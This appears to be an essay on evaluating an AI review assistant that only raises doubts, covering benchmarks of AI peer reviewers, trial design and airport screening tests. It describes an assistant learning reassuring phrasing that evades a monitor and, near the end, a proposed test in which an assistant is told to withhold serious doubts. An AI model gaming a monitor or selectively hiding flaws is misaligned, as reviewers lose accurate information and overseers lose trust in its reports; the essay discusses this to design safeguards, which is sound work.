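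But a format can't control what the words mean. "Is there any reason to hold up such a careful change?" is phrased as a question but works as an approval. "Apart from the spelling mistake on line 3, does anything still need fixing?" raises a true doubt about one line and suggests that the others are fine. A loaded question can also discourage approval by implying that only a careless reviewer would accept the change.

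A method from another field suggests how to catch questions that give away the answer. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rephrase problems so that a second model reasons about them better. The first model could cheat by including the answer in its rephrasing, so it loses points if its wording makes the correct answer much easier for a third model to predict.

A monitoring model could estimate the chance that an item is flawed, then update the estimate after reading each comment from an assistant that only raises doubts. Training would penalise comments that lower the estimate. If the estimate starts at 1%, a comment that raises it to 15% gets no penalty, but the question about "such a careful change" is penalised if it lowers the estimate to 0.5%. The penalty should apply only to reductions, because a useful doubt has to be able to raise suspicion.

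This test fails when people compare options. A sound doubt about one research proposal makes its rival look better, so a monitor applied to both proposals would penalise every useful doubt about either. The assistant might also learn phrases that reassure people but have no such effect on the monitor. Developers could discover this only by showing people the assistant's comments and measuring how closely they then check the work.

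## How can one tell whether the assistant works?

An assistant works if people decide better with it than they would alone, and counting its correct flags doesn't measure that. Suppose a reviewer working alone would catch 6 of 10 flawed code changes. One assistant flags 8 of the 10, including all 6 that the reviewer would have caught, so the total rises to 8. Another flags only 5, but these include the 4 the reviewer would have missed. If the reviewer reads the unflagged changes as closely as before, they catch all 10. If they read less closely and find only 2 of the 5 unflagged flaws, the total is 7. The flags are the same in both cases, so a team has to watch the reviewer to tell which happened.

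What people do with flags can matter as much as how many flaws the assistant finds. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* simulates the review of food-aid payments. In the simulation, staff fixed fewer errors when the assistant flagged 60% of the detectable errors instead of 80%. The drop was the same when staff corrected 60% of the flagged errors instead of 80%. In both cases, only 17 jurisdictions reached the simulation's target when staff reviewed only flagged cases.

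It still makes sense to test the doubts before running experiments with people. Testing the doubts costs far less, and if most of them are wrong, the experiments aren't worth running.

### Can the assistant name the flaw?

A critic may be right that a solution is flawed but point to the wrong place. The reviewer then checks a sound line, finds nothing wrong and moves on. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested separately whether models could tell that a solution was flawed and whether they could name the error. It used five sets of worked solutions to problems in fields such as medicine, mathematics and programming. Experts had confirmed the sound solutions and described the errors in most of the flawed ones.

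On medical questions, the best model named the right error in 80% of flawed solutions, compared with 34% for a single clinician. On graduate-level science questions, the best model named it in 69%. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed science solutions from sound ones, but worse at explaining what was wrong.

The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the bad reasoning in 40% of cases and human experts in 26%. Some of these failures may be marking errors, because experts often described the same error differently. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

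### Planting errors

Researchers can plant errors in longer documents to test whether critics catch them. For the AAAI-26 benchmark, Biswas and colleagues had a language model plant 783 errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The conference's review system caught 64% of them, and a model given a single prompt caught 43%. The system did best on errors in technical correctness (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%). One of its intermediate stages had caught 53% of the significance errors, but the final review left some of them out.

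Two people then inspected 35 of the planted errors. They agreed that 22 were worth raising in a review and 9 were too minor, and disagreed about the other 4. If that sample is typical, a critic that caught every error worth raising and ignored the rest would score about 63%, almost the same as the system's actual score. The benchmark also reports no false-alarm rate, so a critic could score well by objecting to everything.

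Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* by including unaltered copies of the papers they used. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested 12 systems. The best system in astrophysics caught 71% of the errors, and a different one caught 81% in machine learning. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on unaltered copies were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of these were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

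Those percentages are shares of flags, so they don't measure how much work the flags create. The researchers' own system had a false-flag rate of only 2.8% in astrophysics, but it raised 106 flags on 15 unaltered papers, or about seven per paper. AI models also did most of the judging, and a person checked the results for only one paper.

A test result applies to the whole set-up, not just the model. With the same model and tools, more detailed instructions raised one system's detection rate in astrophysics from 29% to 61%. A team that rewrites its assistant's instructions therefore has to test the assistant again.

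### What planted errors miss

A wrong number is easier to plant than a weak idea. Zubeldia and colleagues left out questions about novelty, significance and missing controls because these seldom have a clear right answer.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) describes a test in which AI systems looked for 100 errors planted in 10 psychology papers. The first version of the test was too easy, so Litvak also deleted important information from the papers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. One was a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure and every exclusion, which helps readers rule out selective reporting. Software that accepts only comments attached to a quoted passage could make this weakness worse, because missing text can't be quoted.

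Nobody knows how closely planted errors match the errors authors make. If a critic catches 90% of arithmetic slips and 20% of missing controls, it scores 55% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. But if 80% of the flaws in real papers are missing controls and the rest are arithmetic slips, it catches only 34% of them.

### Scoring findings that nobody has confirmed

Testing the assistant on real work avoids this problem, but there is no complete list of flaws to compare with. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers. They checked the 316 possible mistakes it flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. To estimate recall, they planted 90 errors in other papers, and the system found 60% of them. The 60 papers contained about 440 mistakes if it also found 60% of the natural ones, but nearly 880 if it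 found only 30%.

Experts can instead rate people's criticisms alongside a model's. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, published in May 2026, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. The human criticisms came from the journals' reviewers.

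| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated person on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated person on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2 was clearly better than the top-rated people. But each model could raise at most five criticisms per paper, while people had no limit. The top-rated people raised about twice as many criticisms that passed all three tests as GPT-5.2 did, so the ranking depends on whether one looks at the number of good criticisms or the share that are good.

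About 26% of the models' criticisms matched nothing that a human reviewer had raised, and 82% of these were correct. A benchmark that used the human reviews as its answer key would have marked them all wrong. Expert ratings are also uncertain. When two scientists rated the same criticisms, they agreed on correctness 86% of the time but on significance only 60% of the time.

Experts can't settle every doubt with reasonable effort. Suppose they confirm 60 out of 100 doubts, refute 20 and leave 20 unsettled. Precision then lies between 60% and 80%. Dropping the unsettled doubts would give 75%, which looks exact but assumes that they are right as often as the settled ones.

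### A trial of the whole arrangement

To measure the assistant's effect on decisions, researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without it on items that experts have already judged. The assistant should examine the unaided group's items too, with its flags hidden, as Penda did with its alerts. Researchers can then compare the groups on four kinds of item:

| Item | What to compare | What it reveals |
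|---|---|---|
| Flawed and flagged | Share caught | Whether flags help people find flaws |
| Flawed but not flagged | Share caught | Whether silence makes people relax |
| Sound but flagged | Share wrongly rejected | Whether people believe false doubts |
| Sound and not flagged | Share wrongly rejected | Whether silence spares sound work |

A single accuracy figure could hide a gain on the first row and a loss on the second, as it did in the early trial of breast-screening software.

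The trial should also record time, including the time authors spend answering doubts. If the assistant adds ten minutes per item, some of its benefit may come from looking longer. A third group could work unaided for the same extra ten minutes. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned pilot study that makes this comparison. Fifty students will each complete and lock their own review, then either receive AI feedback or continue alone for an equal period. The researchers will count the major problems the students find, the mistaken concerns they raise and the judgements they change for the worse. Because everyone reviews alone first, the study can't show how people search when flags are visible from the start.

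A trial needs more than one session because people may take weeks to learn to trust an assistant or to tire of it. Researchers could test both groups at the start, after a month and after three months, with new items each time. The unaided group has to take part throughout because practice alone can improve people's decisions. A final round without the assistant would show whether its users had become worse at working alone.

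### Why rare flaws make trials large

Suppose 1% of code changes are flawed, and a team wants to know whether an assistant raises the share of flaws caught from 60% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the team needs about 350 flawed changes in each of two groups, so each group must contain about 35,000 changes. At 15 minutes per change, reading both groups would take 17,500 hours, or roughly ten years of work for one person.

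The effect of the assistant's silence is even harder to measure. If the assistant flags 90% of flaws, detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of unflagged flaws that people catch would take about 385 unflagged flaws per group, and so about 385,000 changes per group. Both calculations treat every decision as independent. Each reviewer would judge many changes, so the true numbers are probably higher.

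Adding flawed items allows a trial to be much smaller. If half the changes were flawed, the first comparison would need only about 700 per group. But people search differently when flaws are common. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. So a trial with many flawed items would probably overstate the share of flaws people catch at work, where flaws are rarer, and might give a wrong estimate of how much the assistant helps.

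### Learning from airport screening

Airports avoid this problem by testing screeners continuously during their ordinary work. Software inserts stored images of bombs, guns and knives into the X-rays of 1–4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was a test.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one airport over four years. About 100 tests per screener usually gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. As average scores rose above 90%, the screeners became harder to tell apart, and by the last half-year the same reliability took 189 tests. If a poor score has consequences for the screener, the researchers recommend a reliability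 of at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 tests.

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who did better on the inserted images were more likely to find these items, but the overall detection rate was lower, at 79%. A score of 90% on inserted images therefore doesn't mean a screener would find 90% of real threats.

Some inserted threats look artificial. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that about one image in six had a visible oddity, such as a bomb lying at a strange angle to everything else in the tray. Badly aligned threats were easier to spot, but the effect was small. The researchers estimate that without them, screeners would have missed 12.8% of the inserted threats instead of 11.7%.

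A software team could similarly slip test changes into its review queue, with a safeguard to keep them out of the finished product. The team would need both flawed changes that the assistant is known to miss and sound ones that it wrongly flags. The airport data couldn't show false alarms because screeners also rejected bags for ordinary reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid.

A reviewer who handles 50 changes a week, 3% of them tests, would need more than a year to complete 100 tests. The team could therefore judge its overall performance long before it could judge any one reviewer's. The tests may also keep reviewers alert, so the team can't assume that people will do as well once the tests stop.

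### Testing the design's own claims

An assistant that can only raise doubts also needs tests of its own. The three that follow are proposals, not established methods.

Researchers could test for hidden verdicts by privately asking the assistant whether each of 400 items was sound, then showing outsiders only its comments and having them guess its answers. Outsiders should do better than chance, because a serious doubt is evidence of a flaw. Researchers could measure what the wording adds by giving one group the original comments and another the same doubts restated in a plain, uniform style. If the first group guesses correctly 85% of the time and the second 75%, the assistant's phrasing reveals something about its verdicts that the doubts alone do not.

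To test for uneven doubt, researchers could write equally strong cases for two rival options, copy each case, and plant the same flaw in the two copies. The assistant should catch the flaw equally often on each side and raise equally few false alarms about the sound versions. Researchers need both comparisons because an assistant could raise false alarms about 5% of sound work on each side while catching 90% of one side's flaws and 60% of the other's.

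The benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues suggests that such gaps can be large. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 58% of planted citation errors in machine learning but only 18% in astrophysics. However, the errors weren't matched for difficulty, since general knowledge was enough to catch 14 of the 45 in machine learning and only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics.

The most demanding test would check whether people with a bad assistant are no worse off than people with none. People would use a good assistant for several weeks. Researchers would then instruct it to withhold doubts about serious flaws while still raising true but minor ones, and compare its users with an unaided group. The work would consist only of test items, so mistakes couldn't harm anyone outside the experiment. Participants would have to know in advance that the assistant might fail, which could make them more careful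 than they would be at work.

The breast-screening experiments came close to this by choosing cancers that the software had missed, and readers caught fewer of them with its help than without it. But that software failed by accident, whereas a model told to withhold doubts could do so for the flaws that people are least likely to notice. If users would catch 60% of flaws alone, researchers would need about 1,200 flawed items in each group to show that the model lowers that rate by at most 5 percentage points. If the rate fell to 45%, the team would know that a model that behaved this way would make users miss 15 more flaws in every 100, and could weigh that loss against the flaws that the honest version helps people catch.
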